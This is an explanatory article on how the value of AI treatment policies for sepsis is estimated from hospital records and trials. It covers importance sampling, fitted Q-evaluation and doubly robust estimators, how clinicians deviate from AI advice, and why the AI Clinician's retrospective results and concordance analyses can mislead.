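# Evaluating AI treatment policies when clinicians deviate from them: off-policy evaluation, trials and their limits

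## The policy, the advice and the treatment a patient receives

An AI treatment policy is a computer system that uses a patient's data to recommend drugs, doses or other care. A clinician sees the recommendation and decides what to give. Whether such a system improves outcomes depends on the quality of its recommendations and on what clinicians do with them. Researchers have studied this using past hospital records, mathematical models, experiments with clinicians, observation of systems in use, and randomised trials.

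Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, intravenous fluid no longer keeps blood pressure up, so doctors add a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors have traditionally given at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight first and started a vasopressor only if the shock persisted, but the right balance between the two is still disputed.

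"Ruth Silva" is the pseudonym of a 76-year-old woman whose intensive care record is in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a large academic hospital. She was on a ventilator with undiagnosed sepsis and low blood pressure. Her doctor increased her fluids and left the vasopressor dose unchanged. The AI Clinician, a system first built at Imperial College London to recommend doses of both, would have increased the vasopressor and left the fluids unchanged. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed her case and three others to 24 intensive care clinicians, with the system's advice included for three of the four patients. One participant, advised to start a vasopressor, at first agreed, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. One patient can therefore have three different treatments: what a doctor chooses unprompted,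 what the system recommends, and what a doctor chooses after reading the recommendation.

### Policies, outcomes and value

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every patient state. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and laboratory results, and for each four-hour period it picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. Its policy is in effect a table of 750 rows with one combination marked in each. A similar table can describe the doctors' practice, with each row showing the share of patients in that state who received each combination. This is the behaviour policy, the rule clinicians followed in choosing the treatments in the data. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers usually have to estimate it. The target policy is the one whose effect they want to know, here the AI's.

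A potential outcome, written Y(a), is what would happen to a patient who received treatment a. Ruth Silva has one potential outcome for more fluid and another for more vasopressor. She received more fluid, so no record contains the second outcome.

The value of a policy is the average outcome patients would have if it chose their treatment. If the outcome is survival, the value is a survival rate. Researchers often use a score instead. For example, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gave each sepsis patient +100 for surviving and −100 for dying. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of a target policy from data that a different policy produced. One large family of methods gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the target policy would have given.

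### Three values that are easy to confuse

Let A be the treatment a clinician chooses without advice, R the recommended treatment, and D the treatment the clinician chooses after seeing R. The average of Y(A) is the value of current care. The average of Y(R) is the *value if always followed*, meaning that someone carries out every recommendation exactly. The average of Y(D) is the *value when offered*. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) draw the same distinctions in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They call the average of Y(D) the "intent-to-treat value". Their "automation benchmark" is the rule that would be best if every recommendation took effect directly.

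An AI policy, the advice a clinician sees and the treatment a patient receives can differ widely. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat difficult sepsis cases on paper, some with an AI recommendation and some without. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose one with the top rating.

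| Quantity | Who settles the treatment | Top-rated choices |
|---|---|---|
| Value of current care | Physician without advice | 47.1% |
| Value if always followed | The AI (simulated) | 31.8% |
| Value when offered | Physician shown a single recommendation | 56.3% |

These percentages measure the quality of decisions on six deliberately hard cases, so they reflect patient outcomes only as far as the panel judged correctly. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. The gap between the second and third rows is much wider than that gain, and anyone who judged this system by its recommendations alone would have expected it to make decisions worse.

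The value when offered also need not lie between the other two, and in the table it is above both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a decision-maker who follows the advice some of the time and old habits otherwise. They show that the resulting mixture can do better than both policies or worse than both. In sepsis, for example, a policy might hold back fluid because it also recommends an early vasopressor. If the doctor holds back the fluid but doesn't give the vasopressor early, the patient gets neither.

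A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to compare the value when offered with the value of its current care. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* similarly frames the question as whether an AI-guided strategy does better than usual care. A developer's retrospective study normally estimates the value if always followed instead. For example, in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), each competing policy is a set of probabilities over 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The study uses past records to estimate how patients would fare if those probabilities governed their treatment, without accounting for doctors who might disagree.

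Sivaraman and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for their own system before running the 2026 experiment. On the records of 6,928 patients, with survival scored as +15 and death as −15, the AI's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the treating clinicians (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower, though the interval included zero. This gave some indication, before the experiment, that the advice was weaker in complex cases. The records could not be used to learn how physicians would judge weak advice, because none of the treating doctors had seen any.

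A silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients but nobody sees its output, has the same gap. It shows A and R for each patient but never D. Because D depends on the people and the setting, the value when offered is not a fixed property of the software, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another that runs the same code. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the response to a given recommendation may change with the interface, the accompanying explanation and the user's experience of the tool.

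### How clinicians depart from the advice

Some clinicians ignore the AI's advice. In the 2023 study, seven of the 24 clinicians made every decision as they would have without it. They made 21 decisions with advice, and in three of these they never mentioned the recommendation, although the researchers had asked them to think aloud.

A clinician overrides advice in the fuller sense by reading it, weighing it and declining it. One of the same seven clinicians considered a recommendation for a vasopressor and 75 ml of fluid over four hours, and rejected both parts, suspecting that the patient's high blood sugar was making her lose fluid in her urine. This would look the same as inattention in a hospital's records. The difference matters for improving the system, because a more prominent display might reduce inattention but would not address a reasoned objection.

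More often clinicians follow part of the advice. The largest group in the 2023 study, twelve people, accepted the recommendation on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both in 14 of their 36 decisions. They also argued with the amounts. Another participant said of the 75 ml dose that it was "like sprinkling water on her". With doses, compliance becomes a matter of degree. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 doctors prescribe for a mannequin before and after seeing advice, and measured influence as

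(final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose).

A doctor who first chose 100 ml an hour, read advice to give 300 and settled on 200 scores 0.5 for moving halfway to the advice. The doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of trials, but they often stopped well short of the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, the final fluid dose still differed from a safe recommendation by 171 ml an hour on average. A study that sorts patients into "followed" and "not followed" has to choose how close to the advice a dose must be to count as followed, and its result may depend on that choice.

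Delay is even harder to classify. One clinician in the 2023 study did not object to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids failed. In data divided into four-hour periods, this plan can look like full agreement or, if the drug starts a little later, like a refusal followed by a change of mind.

Advice adaptation means using a recommendation to reach a plan that differs from both the advised plan and the one the clinician would have chosen alone. The 2026 experiment included a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure was falling although she was already receiving a vasopressor. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose to add a vasopressor and avoid fluids 18 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. The AI had recommended a different plan, one step away in either the fluid or the vasopressor.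 A concordance analysis compares patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those whose treatment did not. It would put patients treated this way in the second group, as if the advice had not affected their care.

Finally, long use of the system may change how clinicians work, even when it is off. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, before and after their centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study had no randomised comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the effect is real, the value of current care changes as clinicians use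 the system, and a hospital that switches it off after a year may not get back the care it had before.

Clinicians often have good reasons to deviate. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 study said they would want a bedside test before deciding, such as raising the patient's legs or an ultrasound scan, to see whether more fluid would help. The system had no access to the results of such tests. Clinicians also feel pressure to comply. Those interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) wanted to be free to ignore advice they thought wrong, but worried about their legal position if the medical record showed they had disagreed with it.

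### Confounding, overlap and randomisation

Confounding arises when a factor affects both treatment and outcome. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so a naive comparison can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Analysts can adjust for severity if the record contains it, but not for a doctor's unrecorded bedside impression. Confounding by unrecorded factors is called unmeasured confounding, and no statistical test on the records can rule it out.

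Overlap means that clinicians sometimes gave similar patients each treatment the target policy would give. Without it, the records contain no evidence about the policy's choice. Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on sepsis records and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This happened because almost all of those patients had received aggressive care, many had died, and there were no untreated patients to show that doing nothing was worse.

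Randomisation ensures that the groups differ only by chance in severity and every other characteristic, recorded or not. Researchers can randomise either the treatment itself or whether the clinician sees the advice. The second design directly compares the policy's value when offered as advice with the value of current care, so researchers don't need to model how clinicians respond.

### Treatment advice and risk alerts

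Most medical AI estimates a risk, suggests a diagnosis or flags a possible error, and leaves treatment decisions to the clinician. Developers can check a diagnosis against an expert's reading or a later test, but a vasopressor dose usually has no agreed right answer, and its effect is hard to separate from those of the treatments before and after it. The value if always followed is undefined for a risk score until someone specifies what to do when the score is high.

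Studies of alerts and diagnostic aids therefore cannot establish whether a treatment policy is good. They are still useful evidence of how clinicians respond, which past records leave out, and some of them used randomisation. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes a trial by Scott and colleagues that randomised the order in which sites switched on a visible alert for septic shock. The rate of early sepsis treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it. An alert that changes treatment so little can do little to help patients, however accurate its predictions are.

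## Estimating a policy's value from past treatment records

Suppose a hospital has the records of 100 patients with severe sepsis. Doctors gave a drug to 20 of them, and 12 of the 20 survived. Of the other 80 patients, 40 survived. An AI policy would give the drug to every such patient, and the hospital wants to know how many would survive if doctors always followed the policy.

Under the doctors' own policy, 52 of the 100 survived. Only the 20 treated patients provide evidence about the AI's policy, so the simplest estimate counts each of them as five patients. The 12 survivors count as 60, and the estimated value is 60% survival. This is importance sampling, an old statistical technique. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) adapts it to policies that make a series of decisions.

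### Weighting past patients

Let s be a patient's state and a the treatment the patient received. The behaviour policy b(a | s) is the probability that doctors give treatment a to a patient in state s, and the target policy π(a | s) is the probability that the AI would give it. For a single decision, the importance weight is

w = π(a | s) / b(a | s).

The AI always gives the drug and doctors gave it to 20% of these patients, so a treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. An untreated patient has a weight of 0/0.8 = 0. With n patients, where Yᵢ is 1 if patient i survived and 0 if not, the ordinary importance sampling estimate is

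V = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ = (1/100) × (5 × 12) = 0.60.

The method works because the doctors' probabilities cancel. Doctors give treatment a with probability b(a | s), and each patient who receives it is weighted by π(a | s)/b(a | s). On average, treatment a therefore contributes in proportion to π(a | s), as it would if the AI had chosen the treatments.

An estimator's bias is the gap between the average of its estimates over many repeated samples and the true value, and its variance is how much its estimates differ from one sample to the next. The mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy, is the variance plus the square of the bias. Ordinary importance sampling has no bias if its assumptions hold and the probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are exactly right, but its variance can be very large.

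Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the example the weights add up to 100, so both formulas give 60%. They differ when chance makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose that in the long run doctors give the drug to one such patient in four, but by chance only 20 of these 100 received it. The correct weight is then 4. The ordinary estimate falls to 48%, although 60% of the treated patients survived, while the weighted estimate is 48/80, still 60%. Precup and her co-authors explain that an unusually large weight also appears in the weighted estimate's denominator, which reduces its effect.

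The weighted estimate has some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. With one patient the weight cancels, and the estimate is just that patient's outcome under the doctor's care. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes the same pattern in a more elaborate weighted estimator, which starts at the value of the behaviour policy and moves towards that of the target policy as data accumulate. With little usable data, a weighted estimate may therefore make a new policy's value look closer to that of current care than it is.

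Most analysts accept this bias because a weighted average of survival scores always stays within the range of the scores, while an ordinary importance sampling estimate can fall outside it. Gottesman and colleagues used a scale of −100 to +100, and the estimators that did not normalize the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range.

### Effective sample size

The 60% in the example comes from 20 patients, not 100. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%, which includes the 52% who survived under current care. When weights vary from patient to patient, the amount of information is harder to see, and analysts summarise it as an effective sample size:

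ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example this is 100²/(20 × 5²) = 20. The formula goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and *balance* (2023), a paper on software for reweighting survey samples, includes a short proof. If the weights are fixed and every outcome has the same variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σ wᵢ²/(Σ wᵢ)². An unweighted average of m patients' outcomes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size.

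The effective sample size is a rough guide. In a medical study, the weights used to calculate it are themselves estimates. The formula also ignores which outcome the analyst is averaging, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that this omission may introduce substantial error. Because the effective sample size measures only variance, an estimate can have a large one and still be biased.

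### What has to be true of the records

The estimate of 60% assumes that the 20 treated patients were like the 80 untreated patients. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 were much sicker than the rest. Doctors gave the drug to 10 of these, and 4 survived. They also gave it to 10 of the 80 less sick patients, and 8 survived. The totals are the same as before, with 20 treated and 12 alive. But survival with the drug was 40% among the sicker patients and 80% among the others, so if all 100 had received it, we would expect 8 + 64 = 72 to survive.

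If the records identify the sicker patients, an analyst can correct the estimate by weighting. Doctors treated half of the sicker patients and one in eight of the others, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2 in the first group and 8 in the second. The estimate becomes (2 × 4 + 8 × 8)/100 = 72%, and the effective sample size falls from 20 to about 15. Without that information, the analyst will report 60%, and adding more patients recorded in the same way would not correct the error.

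The method therefore assumes no unmeasured confounding. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, examine this assumption for data that merge different patients into one category. They prove that, for a single decision, the records determine the policy's value if and only if all patients merged into a category need the same weights. In the example, leaving out severity would not bias the estimate if doctors had treated sicker and less sick patients at the same rate. A table of states like the AI Clinician's must meet this condition at every step of a patient's stay, so each row must record whatever doctors were reacting to, including how the patient responded to earlier doses.

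Overlap requires b(a | s) to be above zero wherever π(a | s) is above zero. If doctors had never given the drug, the weight would be 1/0. In practice, most problems come from near-violations. If doctors had given the drug to one patient in 100, that patient would have a weight of 100, and the estimated survival rate would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient survived.

The analyst also needs a good estimate of the behaviour policy. With a table of states, the usual estimate is the number of times doctors gave treatment a in state s, divided by the number of times a patient was in state s. With more detailed states, analysts train a model to predict the doctor's choice. The counts can be small. Gottesman and colleagues had 19,275 patients who stayed for 13 four-hour periods on average, or about 250,000 decisions in all. With 750 states and 25 treatments, that averages about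 13 decisions per state-treatment pair, and fewer for treatments doctors seldom chose. Errors matter most for these rarely chosen treatments, because estimating a probability as 1% when it is really 2% doubles the weight.

Treatments must mean the same thing in the data as they will in future use. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a recorded action may be an order for a drug rather than its delivery. Grouping doses creates a similar problem when one category covers everything from a moderate to a very large volume of fluid. The records then give the average result of the doses doctors chose within that category, and a future doctor told to give "the highest category" may choose differently.

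Finally, the patients used to evaluate a policy should not be the ones used to develop it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that importance sampling is no longer unbiased if the target policy depends on the evaluation data. A policy tuned to past patients will tend to agree with doctors whose patients did well by chance. Researchers therefore normally set aside a group of patients for evaluation.

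Even if all of this holds, the formulas estimate the policy's value if always followed. They would estimate its value when offered if an analyst set π to the probability that a doctor would give each treatment after seeing the advice, but the analyst cannot get that probability from past records.

### Long sequences

A patient in intensive care receives a series of treatments. At step t the patient is in state sₜ, receives treatment aₜ and gets a score yₜ, which may be zero until the end of the stay. Most studies count later scores slightly less, by multiplying them by a discount factor such as 0.95 for each step that passes, but the formulas are easier to read without it. The importance weight up to step t is the product of the weights for the separate decisions:

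wₜ = [π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ)].

Many AI policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend exactly one treatment in each state. A single departure from the recommendation makes the product zero, and the patient drops out of the calculation. Suppose doctors match the policy 70% of the time at each step, independently. After 10 steps, about 28 in 1,000 patients (0.7¹⁰) still match it. After 18 steps, which is 72 hours in four-hour periods, fewer than 2 in 1,000 do, and each has a weight of about 614. A researcher would need the records of more than 60,000 patients to have 100 who match. If doctors matched the policy 90% of the time, about 150 in 1,000 patients would remain after 18 steps, so the loss depends heavily on how much the policy differs from existing practice.

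*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics by the system's developers, acknowledges that importance sampling allows little inference where the doctors' policy and the AI's policy differ, whichever made the better decision. The AI can only improve on doctors' decisions where it disagrees with them, and those are the decisions the method has the least data for evaluating.

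A common remedy is to soften the policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the alternatives. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero. But most of the weights are minute, and the gain in information is small. If there are only two treatments and doctors choose the recommended one 70% of the time, the effective sample size after T steps is roughly n/mᵀ, where m is the sum of π²/b over the two treatments. For 1,000 patients and 18 steps this gives:

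| How often the target policy gives the recommended treatment | Patients with a weight above zero | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 70%, the same as doctors | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A policy that shifts doctors' habits halfway towards the recommendation keeps a hundred times as much information as one that always follows it. But the two policies have different values, so an estimate for the first doesn't simply apply to the second.

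The same collapse occurs with real records. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a deterministic sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that, on average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods against 13 in the full group, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors' treatment to differ from the policy's. Using the doctors' own most common choice in each state as the policy raised the number only to 167. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the policies were probabilistic, but the effective sample size among 500 patients was still between 1.0 and 2.1 for every policy except the doctors' own. For one policy, a single patient had more than 99.9% of the total weight.

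Errors in the estimated behaviour policy also multiply across steps. If doctors choose a treatment half the time and the analyst's model puts it at 45%, the weight for one step is 11% too large. A patient who receives that treatment for 18 steps has a weight 6.7 times the correct value.

### Per-decision weighting

Some of the loss is avoidable when scores arrive during the stay. A score at step 3 cannot depend on what the doctor does at step 10, so there is no reason to discard it when the doctor departs from the policy at step 10. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each score only by the decisions made up to that point:

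V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜyᵢₜ,

where wᵢₜ is the weight of patient i up to step t and yᵢₜ is the score at that step. Precup and her co-authors proved that, like the ordinary estimator, it has no bias. With 1,000 diabetic patients scored every four hours on whether their blood glucose is in range, and doctors who match the policy 70% of the time, about 700 patients inform the first score, 490 the second and 28 the tenth.

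Per-decision importance sampling usually helps little in sepsis studies. If the only score is survival at the end, that score depends on every earlier decision, so the formula reduces to ordinary importance sampling.

The weighted version has more than one form. Jiang and Li divide the scores at each step by the average weight at that step, while Precup and her co-authors divide all the scores by one total over all steps. Two studies that report "weighted per-decision" estimates may therefore have calculated them differently. Jiang and Li describe their form as the most practical estimator in the importance sampling family. It has lower variance than the unweighted version, whose variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

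### Fitted Q-evaluation

Instead of searching for patients whose entire treatment matched the policy, an analyst can predict what would have happened under it. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a simple way to do this called fitted Q-evaluation. Q is the usual symbol for the expected total of future scores when a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the target policy chooses all later treatments. For a deterministic policy, where π(s) is the treatment it recommends in state s, the procedure is:

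1. Start with q₀(s, a) = 0 for every state and treatment.
2. In round k, give each recorded step the label yₜ + qₖ₋₁(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)). This is the score at that step plus the previous round's prediction for the next state, assuming the policy chooses the treatment there. After the final step of a stay there is nothing to add.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the labels from sₜ and aₜ. Its predictions are qₖ.
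4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rounds cover the length of a stay.
5. Average q(s₁, π(s₁)) over the patients' first states. The result is the estimated value.

If the policy is probabilistic, the analyst replaces q(s, π(s)) by the average of q(s, a) over the treatments the policy might give.

Suppose a stay has two steps and the policy recommends a vasopressor at the first. Ten patients received one, after which six improved and four remained in shock. A regression for the second step, fitted to everyone who reached it, predicts 90% survival for improved patients and 50% for those still in shock, provided they then receive what the policy recommends. Fitted Q-evaluation labels each of the ten patients with the matching prediction and averages the labels, which gives an estimate of 74% survival. If none of the ten received the recommended treatment at the second step, importance sampling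 would discard them all. Fitted Q-evaluation would still use them to estimate how patients respond to the first treatment, and would rely on other patients for the evidence on the second step.

Joining patients' histories in this way greatly reduces variance, but it requires the state to include everything from the past that affects later outcomes. In the example, the method pools patients who improved after a vasopressor with patients who improved after a litre of fluid from then on. If the fluid does damage that appears only later, and the state does not include how much fluid a patient has had, the estimate will be wrong.

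The regression can also be wrong, either because it is too simple to capture real differences between patients or because it is so flexible that it fits noise. Errors in one round then enter the labels for the next. Jiang and Li object that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data. Fitted Q-evaluation will return a plausible survival rate even for a treatment that doctors almost never gave, by extrapolating from the treatments they did give. With importance sampling, extreme weights would at least make the problem visible.

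A related method builds a statistical simulator of patients from the records and runs the policy in it. It has similar strengths and weaknesses, but errors in predicting a patient's next state accumulate as the simulation goes on.

### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator begins with a prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For one decision, the estimate for a single patient is

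v(s) + w × [Y − q(s, a)].

Here q(s, a) is the predicted outcome for the treatment the patient received, and v(s) is the predicted outcome under the target policy. The term in brackets is the prediction error for this patient.

In the original example of 100 patients, 12 of the 20 treated survived. If a poor regression predicts that 70% of treated patients survive, using it alone would put the policy's value at 70%. It predicts 14 survivors among the 20 treated patients instead of 12, so the correction is 5 × (12 − 14)/100, or −10 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 60%. If the regression correctly predicts 60% but the analyst uses a weight of 4 instead of 5, the errors among treated patients add up to zero, so the estimate is still 60%. If the regression and the weight are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 62%. The estimator is called doubly robust because, given enough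 data, it is right if either the regression or the behaviour policy is right.

For a sequence, the correction happens at every step:

v(s₁) + Σₜ wₜ [yₜ + v(sₜ₊₁) − q(sₜ, aₜ)],

with v set to zero after the final step. The analyst averages this over patients. If q predicts well, the brackets are small, and multiplying them by large weights does less damage than multiplying the outcomes themselves. Jiang and Li, who extended the estimator from single decisions to sequences, proved that in some settings its variance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the lowest any unbiased estimator can reach.

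That lowest variance may still be high because, as Jiang and Li also show, a good prediction removes the variation that comes from which treatment doctors chose, but not the variation in how patients respond. A patient whose treatment matches the policy for 18 steps and who then dies unexpectedly still enters the average with a weight in the hundreds. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator divides the weights by their sum, as weighted importance sampling does, which lowers the variance but adds a little bias. Their MAGIC method mixes the weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely predictive one in proportions chosen to minimise the expected error.

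### Which estimator to use

Doubly robust methods have not consistently outperformed the others in tests, although in theory they should. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on a simulator of sepsis patients, in which they could calculate each policy's true value, and checked how well different estimators ranked them. The ranking from fitted Q-evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and 0.66 for the learned patient simulator. The weighted doubly robust estimator came last with 0.64, although it combined the two that did best. Estimation was easier than it would be in a hospital, because there were 10,000 simulated patients, every treatment occurred in every kind of state, and treatment was random, so there was no confounding. Fitted Q-evaluation also took by far the most computation, because each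 policy requires its own series of regressions, while importance sampling requires only one model of the doctors' treatment choices for all the policies.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods on eight simulated tasks, none of them medical, and found that no method was clearly best. Even the most successful, a version of MAGIC built on fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Long sequences and large differences between the two policies made every method less accurate. Fitted Q-evaluation did best with limited data. When the estimate of the behaviour policy was poor, simple prediction did better than the methods that used weights, including the doubly robust ones.

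Medical researchers now often choose fitted Q-evaluation when the weights fail. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a stroke registry with 129,000 patients, switched to it after finding that the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. This avoids the extreme weights, but there are still too few patients who were treated as the policy recommends, so the regression has to extrapolate. Other researchers report several estimators side by side. Zhao recommends this, together with the effective sample size and a comparison with simple clinical rules, but treats agreement between estimators only as a diagnostic. The estimators all use the same records, so they can agree closely on a wrong answer if doctors acted on information the records leave out.

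## Retrospective studies of AI treatment policies

The best-known use of these methods in intensive care is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used off-policy evaluation to estimate that the AI Clinician's policy would do better than the doctors' own. They also found, in a concordance analysis, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. A concordance analysis is simpler than off-policy evaluation and easier to misread.

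### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The researchers trained the system on 17,083 admissions with sepsis at one Boston teaching hospital, taken from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database that holds Ruth Silva's record. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals, in a database belonging to the medical device company Philips. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps, and contained 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses.

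A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour records into the 750 states. Each drug had five dose levels (zero and four ranges), which gave the 25 combinations. The researchers gave each patient a single score at the end, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. The Philips database did not include 90-day survival, so the researchers used survival in hospital for its patients.

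For each state and treatment, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states over the next four hours. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. The remaining counts formed a statistical model of how patients respond, which the researchers searched for the best policy using policy iteration. This method starts with random treatments and calculates the expected final score from every state. It then switches each state to the treatment with the highest expected score, and repeats both steps until the treatments stop changing.

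The researchers ran this whole procedure 500 times with different samples of patients. They estimated the value of each resulting policy on the 20% of Boston patients they had set aside, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit. The best of 500 policies will usually look better on those patients than it really is, so the result from the other hospitals deserves more attention.

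### Its estimated value

The researchers used weighted importance sampling and softened the AI's policy so that it gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time. Their median estimate of the policy's value in the other hospitals was 84.5, with the middle half of the estimates between 84.3 and 87.7, compared with 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8) for the doctors' policy. On average, the AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the AI's policy.

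An estimate of 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100 is hard to believe, because it corresponds to a mortality of about 8% at most, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed for 10 to 15 years. The team's later registration of a follow-up study, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a much smaller estimated relative reduction of 10%, which would lower mortality from 16.4% to about 15%.

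A few long-staying survivors may have carried almost all the weight in the estimate. This would fit the discount factor of 0.99, since a survivor who stayed for all 18 steps contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, the same figure as the lower end of the middle half. The result also depended on how the researchers modelled the doctors' behaviour. When they estimated the behaviour policy in 500 different ways, the AI's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit only 66.4% of the time.

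### Concordance analysis

The researchers also compared the dose each patient received with the dose the AI would have recommended. Vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time, and fluid doses 36% of the time. The researchers then averaged the difference between the two doses over each patient's stay and plotted mortality against it. Mortality was lowest where the average difference was near zero, and it rose as doctors gave increasingly more or less than the AI recommended.

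People find this comparison persuasive because it counts actual deaths among tens of thousands of patients and doesn't depend on a weight of 614. Mortality also rises steadily with the gap between the doctor's decision and the AI's, which resembles the dose-response curve of a harmful drug. Wighton's press release for Imperial, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, quotes Aldo Faisal, a senior author, saying that patients had a better chance of survival when the two decisions matched. The release adds that the AI matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time, but patient records can't confirm this for any single decision because they don't show what would have happened under the other choice.

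Some later papers drew stronger conclusions. A 2020 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, describes mortality as lower when prescribers "followed the AI Clinician's suggestions", but the prescribers never saw any suggestions because they treated these patients between 2001 and 2016, before the system existed. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the analysis for a newer model. It infers from the lower mortality at small gaps between the clinicians' treatment and the model's policy that survival could improve if clinicians acted on that policy.

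A policy can do well in this comparison even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival and the AI recommends a low dose for everyone. Of 100 milder patients, 10% die, and doctors give 70 of them the low dose. Of 100 sicker patients, 50% die, and doctors give only 30 of them the low dose. We would expect 7 + 15 = 22 deaths among the 100 patients whose dose matched the AI's recommendation, and 3 + 35 = 38 among the other 100.

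Patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendations may have been easier to treat. Doctors tend to agree about a stable patient, and a system that learned from their records will often agree with them. A patient who is getting worse may need large and changing doses, which leaves more room for the doctor's dose to differ from the system's. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that keeping only patients whose treatment agreed with a new policy leaves a small and biased group. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal were among the co-authors, and the guidelines appeared less than three months after the AI Clinician paper.

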